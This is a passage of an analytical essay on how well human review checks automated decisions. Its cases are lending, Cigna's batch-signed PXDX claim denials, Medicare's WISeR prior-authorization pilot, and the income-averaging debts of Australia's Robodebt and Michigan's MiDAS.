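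When loan officers override a refusal and make the loan, its outcome gives partial evidence of how refused applicants would have repaid. But officers pick the most promising applicants, often for reasons that no database records, so these loans are weak evidence about the rest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when human decision-makers use such unrecorded information, comparing them with an algorithm may give only a range of possible answers.

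The direct solution is to approve a few refused applicants at random. In the example, lending to 50 of the 400 would produce about 25 defaults if they are risky and about 5 if they are fairly safe, which is a clear difference. The test would cost about 100,000 dollars in the first case and earn 20,000 in the second. Some of the borrowers would be unable to repay, so a responsible lender would keep the loans small and exclude the riskiest applicants.

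### Approval rates by group

The same gap makes it hard to tell whether automated lending is fair. If a lender approves 70% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, the difference might reflect real risk, or the lender might be refusing reliable people in the second group. Tests on approved borrowers don't settle this because, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), they systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is across all applicants.

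Auditors may not know which group each applicant belongs to. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit covering 125,345 applicants to an online lender, had to estimate race using BISG, a method that calculates probabilities from a person's surname and where they live.

The car-loan experiment is a rough test of whether replacing people with software shifts lending away from minority areas. The lender assigned applications at random, so if the software had been less successful in largely black areas, it would have made a smaller share of the loans there. Jansen and colleagues found no clear difference in the software's share by the proportion of black, Asian or Hispanic workers in the dealer's area, which suggests that no such shift occurred. This does not show that either the software or the loan officers treated applicants fairly, and a dealer's postcode is weak evidence about an individual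 customer.

Human review can reduce bias or add to it. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both extensive information and explanations from the software. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes how review can go wrong when software passes its uncertain cases to people. Models are often less certain about groups with little past data, so people more often decide those groups' applications. A lender may follow a biased prediction or refuse someone the software would have approved. The review harms the people it was meant to protect if such refusals fall more often on their group.

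### What a person can reconsider

A refused applicant has the best case for reconsideration if the software used wrong data or lacked an important fact. Lu advises consumers to check their credit reports, correct inaccurate records and ask for an explanation where possible. Once a record is corrected, the lender can run the software again, which requires little judgement. If the missing fact appears in no record, such as a lawsuit that is about to end, the applicant needs someone who will listen and has the authority to overrule the software, as the Chinese officers did. An appeal to a person who sees only the same form and score is less likely to succeed.

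In the European Union, under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The American car buyers had a more practical protection, because several other lenders were bidding for the same loan and a buyer wrongly refused by one could still get the car. That protection weakens when lenders rely on the same credit score, because a mistake in the score can lead all of them to refuse.

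## Health insurance denials signed in batches in the United States

A patient whose health insurer refuses a claim cannot send the bill to a different insurer. In many American states, one of the insurer's own doctors must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors signed such refusals at almost one per second. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people 65 or older or disabled, began a pilot in January 2026 that also requires a clinician to review a claim before every denial, but under closer supervision.

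### Software finds the mismatch and a doctor signs

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Alan Muney and his team developed it after Cigna brought him in to look for savings in 2010. They listed tests and procedures, along with the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for each. Software flags a claim for denial if the diagnosis doesn't match the procedure on the list. Flagged claims go to medical directors, who are doctors Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said.

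Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. At ten minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

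A doctor must sign each PXDX denial before it takes effect, but a doctor who never opens the file can't notice that the software is wrong. The chance of catching an error, d, is therefore close to zero, so the denials were effectively fully automated.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give details. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, found the explanation implausible because Cigna had been paying these claims before. But the same list of diagnosis codes can be used both to pay the claims that match and to reject the rest. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims it approves. Cigna could have kept the fast approvals and had doctors review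 the claims that didn't match, much as Canada's visa system leaves refusals to officers.

Muney argued that the list only identifies claims that Cigna has a right to deny, including some for care that could harm the patient. But skipping review can harm patients when the list is wrong, and a list that matches tests to known illnesses is likely to be wrong when a doctor orders a test to find out what the illness is. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Dopke signed the letter refusing to pay. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary.

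### How cheap review made small denials profitable

Before PXDX, a nurse usually screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it before Cigna refused it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Muney said that for cheaper claims, paying the bill cost less.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. The test can help detect nerve damage from diabetes and costs a few hundred dollars. Cigna was paying every claim for it without review. Its officials estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about 2.4 million dollars in medical costs, or about 135 dollars per denial. The table is based on an assumed cost of 200 dollars for an ordinary reviewed denial and 200 dollars for an hour of a doctor's time.

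| | Pay every claim | Deny after ordinary review | Deny in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs saved | none | 2.4 million dollars | 2.4 million dollars |
| Cost of review | none | 3.56 million dollars | about 1,200 dollars |
| Result for the insurer | no change | loss of 1.16 million dollars | gain of about 2.4 million dollars |

With ordinary review, denying claims for the test would have cost Cigna more than paying them. At 1.2 seconds each, doctors could sign a year's worth of denials in about six hours. Removing the review made the denials profitable, and Cigna added the test to the list of procedures it denied in batches.

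Nobody had been checking these claims before PXDX, so it did not replace a careful review. The requirement for a doctor's review had still protected patients by making small denials too expensive to bother with. That protection disappeared once a signature was enough. An insurer could also have looked for a cheaper way to actually review the claims. For the nerve test, any review that cost less than 135 dollars per claim would have left some profit, though less if the reviewers approved many of the claims.

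Cigna also said that PXDX does not deny anyone care, because the reviews take place after the treatment. By then the test has been done, so a denial doesn't save its cost. It only moves the bill from the insurer, or the employer whose plan it manages, to the patient or the clinic. Society saves money only if doctors order fewer unnecessary tests in future. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that the change could raise patients' out-of-pocket costs and "create a negative customer experience".

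### The 5% who appeal

Patients can appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would do so after a PXDX denial. Howrigon said insurers know that many patients will complain but pay the bill. Months of letters may not be worth the trouble for a bill of a few hundred dollars.

About 80% of appeals succeed, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health*, which reports on a lawsuit against Cigna. If patients appealed 5% of 300,000 denials and won 80% of those appeals, Cigna would reverse 12,000 denials and the other 288,000 would stand.

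Appeals at this rate would only slightly reduce the profit from denying the nerve test. Suppose each appeal costs the insurer 300 dollars to handle, and each successful one also costs it the 135 dollars saved by the denial. The 890 appeals a year would then cost about 360,000 dollars, leaving over 2 million of the 2.4 million dollars. About a third of all patients would have to appeal before the denials lost money.

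Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure can't be applied to all denials. It also doesn't show that the denials nobody contested were right. Lenders face the same gap with the applicants they refuse. Cigna could narrow it by having doctors read a random sample of denied claims in full.

The pattern extends beyond Cigna. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, patients and doctors win more than 75% of appeals, but 82% of people don't follow through after a first denial (Howie, 2026, *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*).

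### What state law and the courts require of the doctor

California requires insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of each claim. Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds would comply. Maryland's law on group health plans requires the insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible in each case. The state's regulator said a director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty meeting that standard. A former Cigna official recalled that colleagues had thought the idea might fall into a legal grey zone, but that the company's lawyers approved it.

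Newer laws regulate software directly. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI when they review care, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. Such a rule would not automatically prohibit PXDX, because a licensed doctor signed every denial. A court would still have to determine whether signing a denial counts as making that decision.

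Cigna customers filed a class action in federal court in California in July 2023 over the company's use of an algorithm to deny health claims. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed, Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The customers' health plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. Drozd rejected this reading because it would let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which contradicts the plan's wording.

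Some of the customers could therefore sue Cigna for breaching its duties under the federal law on employee benefits, and some could also sue for unfair competition under California law. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the customers had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed the claims of three of the six customers because, according to Cigna, PXDX had never handled their cases.

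The ruling is narrower than the remark about the button suggests. At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims are plausible, and the reasoning about the doctor's role depends on the wording of the plans. An insurer that promised only "a review" in its plans might get a different ruling on that claim. In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PXDX is an "algorithm".

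The case has not reached trial. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, the parties agreed to drop one more customer from the case, which leaves two. According to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses will testify once for both this case and a second PXDX class action in Connecticut. Three years after the first lawsuit, neither case has resolved whether batch signing is legal.

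### Medicare's pilot with a clinician for every denial

Traditional Medicare seldom used prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, introduced prior authorization for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot is called WISeR, for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, and is scheduled to run through 2031. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

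A private technology company handles the requests in each state. The doctor's office submits the patient's records, and software checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically "wherever possible", but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. The company should normally answer within three days. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor can treat the patient without requesting approval first, but then a clinician at the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

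CMS also planned to exempt doctors from review if their requests consistently meet the rules. This would choose what to review by doctor rather than by case, and would remove review where errors are rarest.

### What contractors earn from a denial

The contractors earn money only when Medicare doesn't pay for a service. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS bases the payment for a denial on the average amount Medicare spends on the service in that region. It applies a discount and a payment rate, then adjusts the result for the quality of the contractor's work. HFMA quotes the American Hospital Association as saying that contractors receive 10–20% of the savings.

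CMS included several protections against unjustified denials. A contractor gets nothing for a denial that the doctor or patient later gets overturned, it can be paid only once per patient for each service, and it must cover the cost of reviewing every resubmission. These rules work well when people contest a denial but do little about a wrong denial that a patient accepts. The experience of private insurers suggests that most patients accept denials.

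Low quality scores reduce a contractor's payments by only 5–10%, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Suppose a contractor earns $150 per denial and makes 10,000 justified denials, for $1.5 million. If it adds 1,200 unjustified denials that nobody contests and loses 10% of its pay for poor quality, it still earns slightly more, about $1.51 million. The stronger deterrent is that CMS can withhold payment altogether or remove a contractor from the pilot.

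The incentive also affects automatic approvals, which clinicians never see. Each contractor runs the software that grants these approvals and earns nothing from them. If the software approves fewer requests, more go to the contractor's clinicians, and some of those end in denials that earn the contractor money. Even a conscientious clinician can't fully correct for this, because each extra review is another chance to refuse a patient who qualified.

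### Backlogs despite automatic approval

In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), the chief executive of Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, says its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. If 80% of requests met that standard, about 70% of all requests would get an immediate yes. The other 30% would wait for a person to review them, and about a third of those should also be approved.

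Many doctors waited far longer than three days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records and published them in September and October 2026. The records include letters in which CMS questioned four of the six contractors during the first three months. The table is based on *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026).

| Contractor | State | Problem that CMS raised |
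|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults that it said did not affect the clinical review. One request in the records EFF obtained had gone unanswered for 83 days.

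Washington's state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, gives the results. Procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. At the University of Washington's hospitals, an answer took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. Cantwell opposes the pilot, but CMS's own letters confirm that delays were common. Back pain kept one patient, 78-year-old Michael Edgerly, from driving or leaving the house. Virtix denied his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after his doctor first applied.

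Most of the documented delays came from problems with the launch rather than from slow clinician review. CMS announced the pilot only about six months before it began. Virtix's portal let only the employee who had submitted a request follow it up, so a hospital could lose track of a case when that person was off sick. Automating decisions could not make up for a missing portal or an unsent letter. Once those problems are fixed, the clinician requirement affects waiting times, because every request the software doesn't approve must wait for a person to review it.

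The comparison with PXDX also depends on what the software replaced. Cigna's doctors refused claims quickly because they hardly reviewed them. WISeR added a review before treatment, which traditional Medicare generally didn't require, so even if it ran perfectly, anyone not automatically approved would wait longer. A contractor's processing time also leaves out the work of the staff hospitals have hired to handle requests and the additional appeals CMS expects to pay for.

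### Whether the clinicians really review

CMS requires a clinician to review each denial, but many doctors doubt that the reviews are genuine. Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association told Howie that its members think a trained physician "would never make some of the denials that are being made". James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told Tahir about a patient who needed spinal surgery. Webb had documented four times that the patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness as the reason. Some doctors suspect that AI invented such details. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any such cases.

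A reviewer may have read the file and still made a mistake like the one about numbness. In the space capsule experiment, 11 people opened every reading they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis. A clinician who sees the software's reason for denial first may skim the records for support and miss the sentence that contradicts it. The patient suffers the same harm as if nobody had read the file, but CMS would need a different remedy.

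Figures from Texas suggest that clinicians there do more than sign denials. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the contractor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. Out of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those were approved later. If the physicians were reading the same records as the software, they reversed its result in 58% of those 38 cases. But some of the increase may have come from doctors sending in missing documents.

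In Washington, Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. Two of the contractors together denied over 20,000 requests. Doctors can resubmit, so these figures may count some patients more than once.

Healthcare Dive notes that private Medicare Advantage plans approve about 92% of requests fully or partly. WISeR's lower rate doesn't by itself show that its denials are wrong, because CMS chose services it believes doctors overuse. The large difference between Texas and Washington is harder to explain, since both contractors are supposed to apply Medicare's coverage rules. Local rules and patients differ somewhat, but CMS questioned Virtix's pattern of denials and required the company to submit a plan to correct its performance.

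The clinicians also work for companies that profit from denials. A patient who knows this has reason to distrust even a careful refusal. CMS could reduce this distrust by publishing how many minutes clinicians spend on each denial and how often they overrule the software. It could also have independent clinicians check a random sample of denials. Paying contractors per review, whatever the outcome, would remove the conflict of interest. CMS already covers the review costs of the regional companies that normally process Medicare claims.

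### The fall in service use

In October 2026 the medical journal JAMA published the first study of the pilot's effect on treatment, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. They used electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026 to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed.

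The researchers also looked at services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did. If use of these services had fallen as much as use of the included ones, something other than WISeR would probably be responsible. The first two columns of the table give the unadjusted changes from *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), and the last column combines them.

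| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Pilot states relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other services in WISeR | −22% | −4% | −19% |
| Planned for WISeR but never added | −2% | +5% | −7% |

The services that CMS left out of WISeR fell by about 7% relative to other states, but the change was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that WISeR caused most of the fall in the services it covered. If the 7% drop reflects a real difference between the states, though, WISeR's own effect would be about 13% rather than 18% or 19%.

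The effect on the people in the pilot could also be larger than these figures. According to Levin-Scherz, the data include patients outside Medicare, whom WISeR doesn't cover. If half of the patients were in traditional Medicare and nobody else's treatment changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among the traditional Medicare patients.

Part of the fall may be treatment that patients received later. Suppose WISeR delays every procedure by four weeks and prevents none. Hospitals would do almost no procedures in the first four weeks and the usual number afterwards. Over 26 weeks, the count would be 15% lower, even though every patient would eventually get the treatment. The whole drop would occur in the first three months, which partly fits the pattern Neprash and Barnett found. But use also stayed below the expected level in the next three months, so a constant delay can't explain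 the whole fall.

Other patients may have gone elsewhere. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told Tahir that he might travel to Kansas for his injections. A doctor in New Jersey said a patient ended up needing more expensive hospital care while waiting for approval. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, either because they knew the treatment didn't meet the rules or because the paperwork took too long. The pilot has clearly removed waste only where doctors knew the treatment didn't meet the rules.

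Neprash said the key question they can't yet answer is whether the care patients didn't receive "was wasteful or necessary". The fall in use can't settle this, because it would look the same whether contractors had refused the right patients or chosen them at random. Answering the question would require following patients whose requests were denied, for example to see whether they later had surgery or took opioids. An independent panel could also review a sample of the denied requests.

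The study also can't show what AI contributed. It measures the effect of requiring approval, and doctors might still have ordered fewer procedures if clerks had handled the requests by hand. Ohio might offer a partial test, because Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. If it did, any early drop in procedures there must have come from the paperwork, the waiting or doctors' expectations, because there were no denials.

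### Congress and the future of the pilot

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. Democrats then tried to repeal the pilot, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up the repeal. In June, the Republican-led House appropriations committee had approved a ban on spending federal money on WISeR or similar programmes. A comparable ban had passed the committee the year before without becoming law, according to Becker's ASC's *Physicians vs. prior authorization*. The new ban also stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

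As of November 2026, Congress had not changed or ended WISeR. The temporary law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to cut off its funding. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, but President Trump, whose administration created the pilot, could veto a repeal.

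## Welfare debts and fraud findings issued without a caseworker in Australia and Michigan

In the 2010s, two public agencies let software decide that people owed the state money and send them the bill, in many cases without even the doctor's signature that Cigna's batch denials carried. Australia's scheme, which the media named Robodebt, reclaimed welfare benefits from 2015 to 2019. The US state of Michigan used a system called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to reclaim unemployment benefits and accuse the recipients of fraud. Both systems estimated income with a shortcut that works only for people whose earnings stay the same.

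### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 notices a week

Income support in Australia depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to the welfare service, Centrelink, and employers report yearly totals to the tax office. For years the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records. If they didn't match, the recipient might have underreported their earnings and been overpaid. Compliance officers examined the files with the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year.

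In 2015 the Australian government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The online version, fully launched in September 2016, sent out about 20,000 notices a week. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), the department expected to make around 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, 39 times as many as before.

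A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme. The table is based on its final report, as reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

| Step | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Compare benefit and tax records | Software | Software |
| Look in the file for an explanation | Officer | Nobody |
| Ask the recipient about the mismatch | Officer | Automated letter |
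| Get detailed pay records | Officer, from the employer | Recipient |
| Establish the income for each fortnight | Officer | Recipient, or software by averaging |
| Decide whether there is a debt | Officer | Software |

Software took over the letters and the arithmetic, but recipients had to do the hardest part of the officer's job, finding out what they had earned in each fortnight. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Ombudsman, described this as a shift of "complex fact finding and data entry functions" to the individual, as reported in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017).

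Recipients were also less able to do this work than the department's officers. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or were unhelpful, and recipients had no legal power to demand pay records from them, as officers did. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters and told officers to direct people to the website, because the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

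Such a change may save little work overall, as a hypothetical calculation shows. If an officer needs two hours per file, checking 783,000 files takes about 1.6 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 900 people. If 40% of recipients respond instead, and each spends five hours finding payslips and typing in the figures, they also spend about 1.6 million hours. The department has saved much staff time, but the total work is the same and nobody has checked the income of the other 60%.

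Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Under Robodebt, recipients had to show that the tax data was misleading. Otherwise, they faced a debt and a possible 10% penalty, and the department could cut their current benefits, take their tax refunds or send in debt collectors.

### How averaging creates a false debt

When a recipient did not supply acceptable details, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had stated, often the whole financial year. This is called income averaging.

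Suppose a woman works 13 of the 26 fortnights in a year, earning 2,000 Australian dollars in each and claiming no benefit. In the other 13 fortnights she has no work, truthfully reports no income and receives a $600 benefit each time. Under a simplified version of the rules, a recipient can earn $200 a fortnight before the benefit falls, then loses 50 cents for every further dollar. The software spreads her $26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each.

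| Fortnights without work | What happened | What the software calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | 0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | 0 | $5,200 |

With the penalty, the department would demand $5,720 from someone who owes nothing, even though every number in its records is correct. If she logs on and sees a request on the website to confirm that she earned $26,000 that year, she will say yes, which leads to the debt. The Royal Commission found that many people did this because they had no warning that the software would average the figure they had confirmed.

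Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earns $400 in one fortnight without reporting it, and nothing in the next, has received $100 too much. The average is $200 a fortnight, which is within the limit, so the software finds no debt.

Officers had sometimes used the method before Robodebt, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual income. It gives the right answer for someone who earned a steady wage over exactly the period the employer stated. But many people on benefits work casually or intermittently, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021). The judge thought this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

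In 2017 one of the government's lawyers defended averaging as lawful "as a last resort" for people who had been given a chance to provide their details and hadn't. But in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients had made contact. Many of the others no longer received benefits and had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

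The expansion also brought in hundreds of thousands of files that were less likely to involve an overpayment. Officers had already examined the most suspicious files from the same years, and the Royal Commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money. Australia withdrew its officers just as it moved on to cases where a false accusation was more likely, whereas radiologists in the MASAI breast screening trial stopped double-reading the scans where mistakes were rarest.

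### What Robodebt earned and cost

The government expected the whole package of welfare checks to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government used the scheme to unlawfully assert debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a wider count of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people.

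The debts were unlawful because averaging could not prove them. Some of the 433,000 people may have been overpaid, but the department had no evidence to show which ones. In 2020 the government therefore promised to refund or cancel every debt based on averaging, including any that reflected real overpayments.

Australia spent about $971 million on setting up, running and winding back the scheme, according to a passage from the Royal Commission's report that the minister Bill Shorten read out in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. The net cost was about $565 million, which implies savings of roughly $406 million, less than a quarter of what the government had expected from the package. Some of the money went on large numbers of temporary staff, whom the department had to bring in to handle enquiries because the online system worked so badly.

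The government settled a class action for $112 million in 2021. The lawyers later appealed against their own settlement because the Royal Commission had revealed that officials tried to mislead earlier investigations, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional legal and administrative costs at up to $73.5 million. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, while those who wanted an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

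The New Daily says the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, which is about the total of the two settlements and the refunded or cancelled debts. But roughly $1.75 billion of that is money the government had no right to demand, so it isn't a loss in the way that compensation and wages are.

Such totals leave out the harm to people who received the demands. Some took out loans or drew on their pensions to pay. The debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the Royal Commission was confident there had been other such tragedies, as Information Age reported.

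### Corrections that changed single cases

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which requires the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. By December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister to explain how averaging produced wrong debts, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

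Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several tribunal members cancelled debts because an average alone cannot show what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department recalculated those debts and kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not ask a higher level of the tribunal to settle the question, though it could have. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them.

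The tribunal members had found the fault in Robodebt, but they could only decide individual cases. The Ombudsman missed it when he reviewed the whole system. In April 2017 he reported many technical problems but was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". He had received the government's 2014 legal advice, but he accepted a false explanation for why it no longer applied and left the question of legality out of his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was legal.

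In August 2018 an outside law firm wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and nobody asked for a final version. When a recipient took the department to court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed in September that averages alone could not prove a debt. In November 2019, just before it settled a second court case, the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone.

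### The legal framework that Australia still lacks

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who summarised the key message of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's report (2023) as "There should have been a human in the loop". The commission's two recommendations on automation were instead for a consistent legal framework and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems. Under the framework, agencies would tell people in plain language when software makes decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts.

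Human review alone would not have been enough to prevent the false debts. In 2015, before the online system existed, department staff handled the cases manually, and they also relied on the tax data whenever a recipient did not respond. An officer who has to approve an averaged debt, and has no time to obtain the pay records, will approve the same false debt that the software would have issued. The process used before both versions had protected people because an officer had to find out what they really earned.

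The government accepted both recommendations, at least in principle. A public consultation on reform ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In its consultation paper, the department had counted 46 instances of legislation that already allow automated decisions. Some contain safeguards, and others do little more than permit automation. In July 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

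Officials who draft new laws have a stricter rule. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) states that a system needs express legal authority if it makes administrative decisions under legislation. This forces departments to raise the question of authority early, but it doesn't limit what Parliament may authorise. In June 2026 Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, criticised a bill that would allow automated decisions in the national disability insurance scheme with few safeguards.

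Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require agencies to assess the risks of automated systems and explain their decisions. It would also generally keep software from making discretionary judgements. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards, according to a news report on Chaney's website (Kate Chaney, 2026). OPAX's page tracking the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no vote.

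Carney is a law professor and former tribunal member, and one tribunal decision had relied on his criticism of averaging. He thinks recent reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct a wrong decision but do little to prevent or stop faults that affect everyone. The history of Robodebt supports this view. People won individual appeals, and outsiders understood the flaw within months of the full launch. Publishing the rules would have helped outsiders find the flaw sooner, but they also needed someone who could make the department stop. The Royal Commission recommended an auditing body with the power to monitor systems, but its recommendation doesn't mention a power to halt them.

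### Fraud findings in Michigan

In 2010, after the 2008 recession, Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government 3.8 billion US dollars, and the state's auditor found that it may have overlooked millions in overpayments, according to Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to process claims and detect fraud. The state laid off many of the agency's staff.

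By August 2015 the agency had used MiDAS to issue roughly 50,000 fraud findings against about 40,000 people. The software made some of these findings alone, and staff had some part in the others.

A fraud finding in Michigan was far more expensive than a debt notice in Australia. Kohl explains in *Automated Stategraft* that claimants had to repay the benefits plus a 400% penalty and interest, so someone who had received $10,000 was billed $50,000 before interest. Kohl, a law professor who has represented some of the accused, writes that MiDAS was applied to claims from as far back as 2007 and that the agency sent notices to outdated addresses. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days lost the right to a hearing on the facts, even if the notice had never arrived.

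Like Robodebt, Michigan's system often relied on averaged earnings. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses his job. He claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks and truthfully reports no wages. Averaged over all 13 weeks, his earnings are $500 a week, so he appears to have worked while claiming benefits. An average like this led to a debt in Australia and a finding of fraud in Michigan, although it can't show whether anyone meant to deceive.

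Penalties and interest from the errors looked like income to the state. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund holding them grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

### Error rates with and without staff

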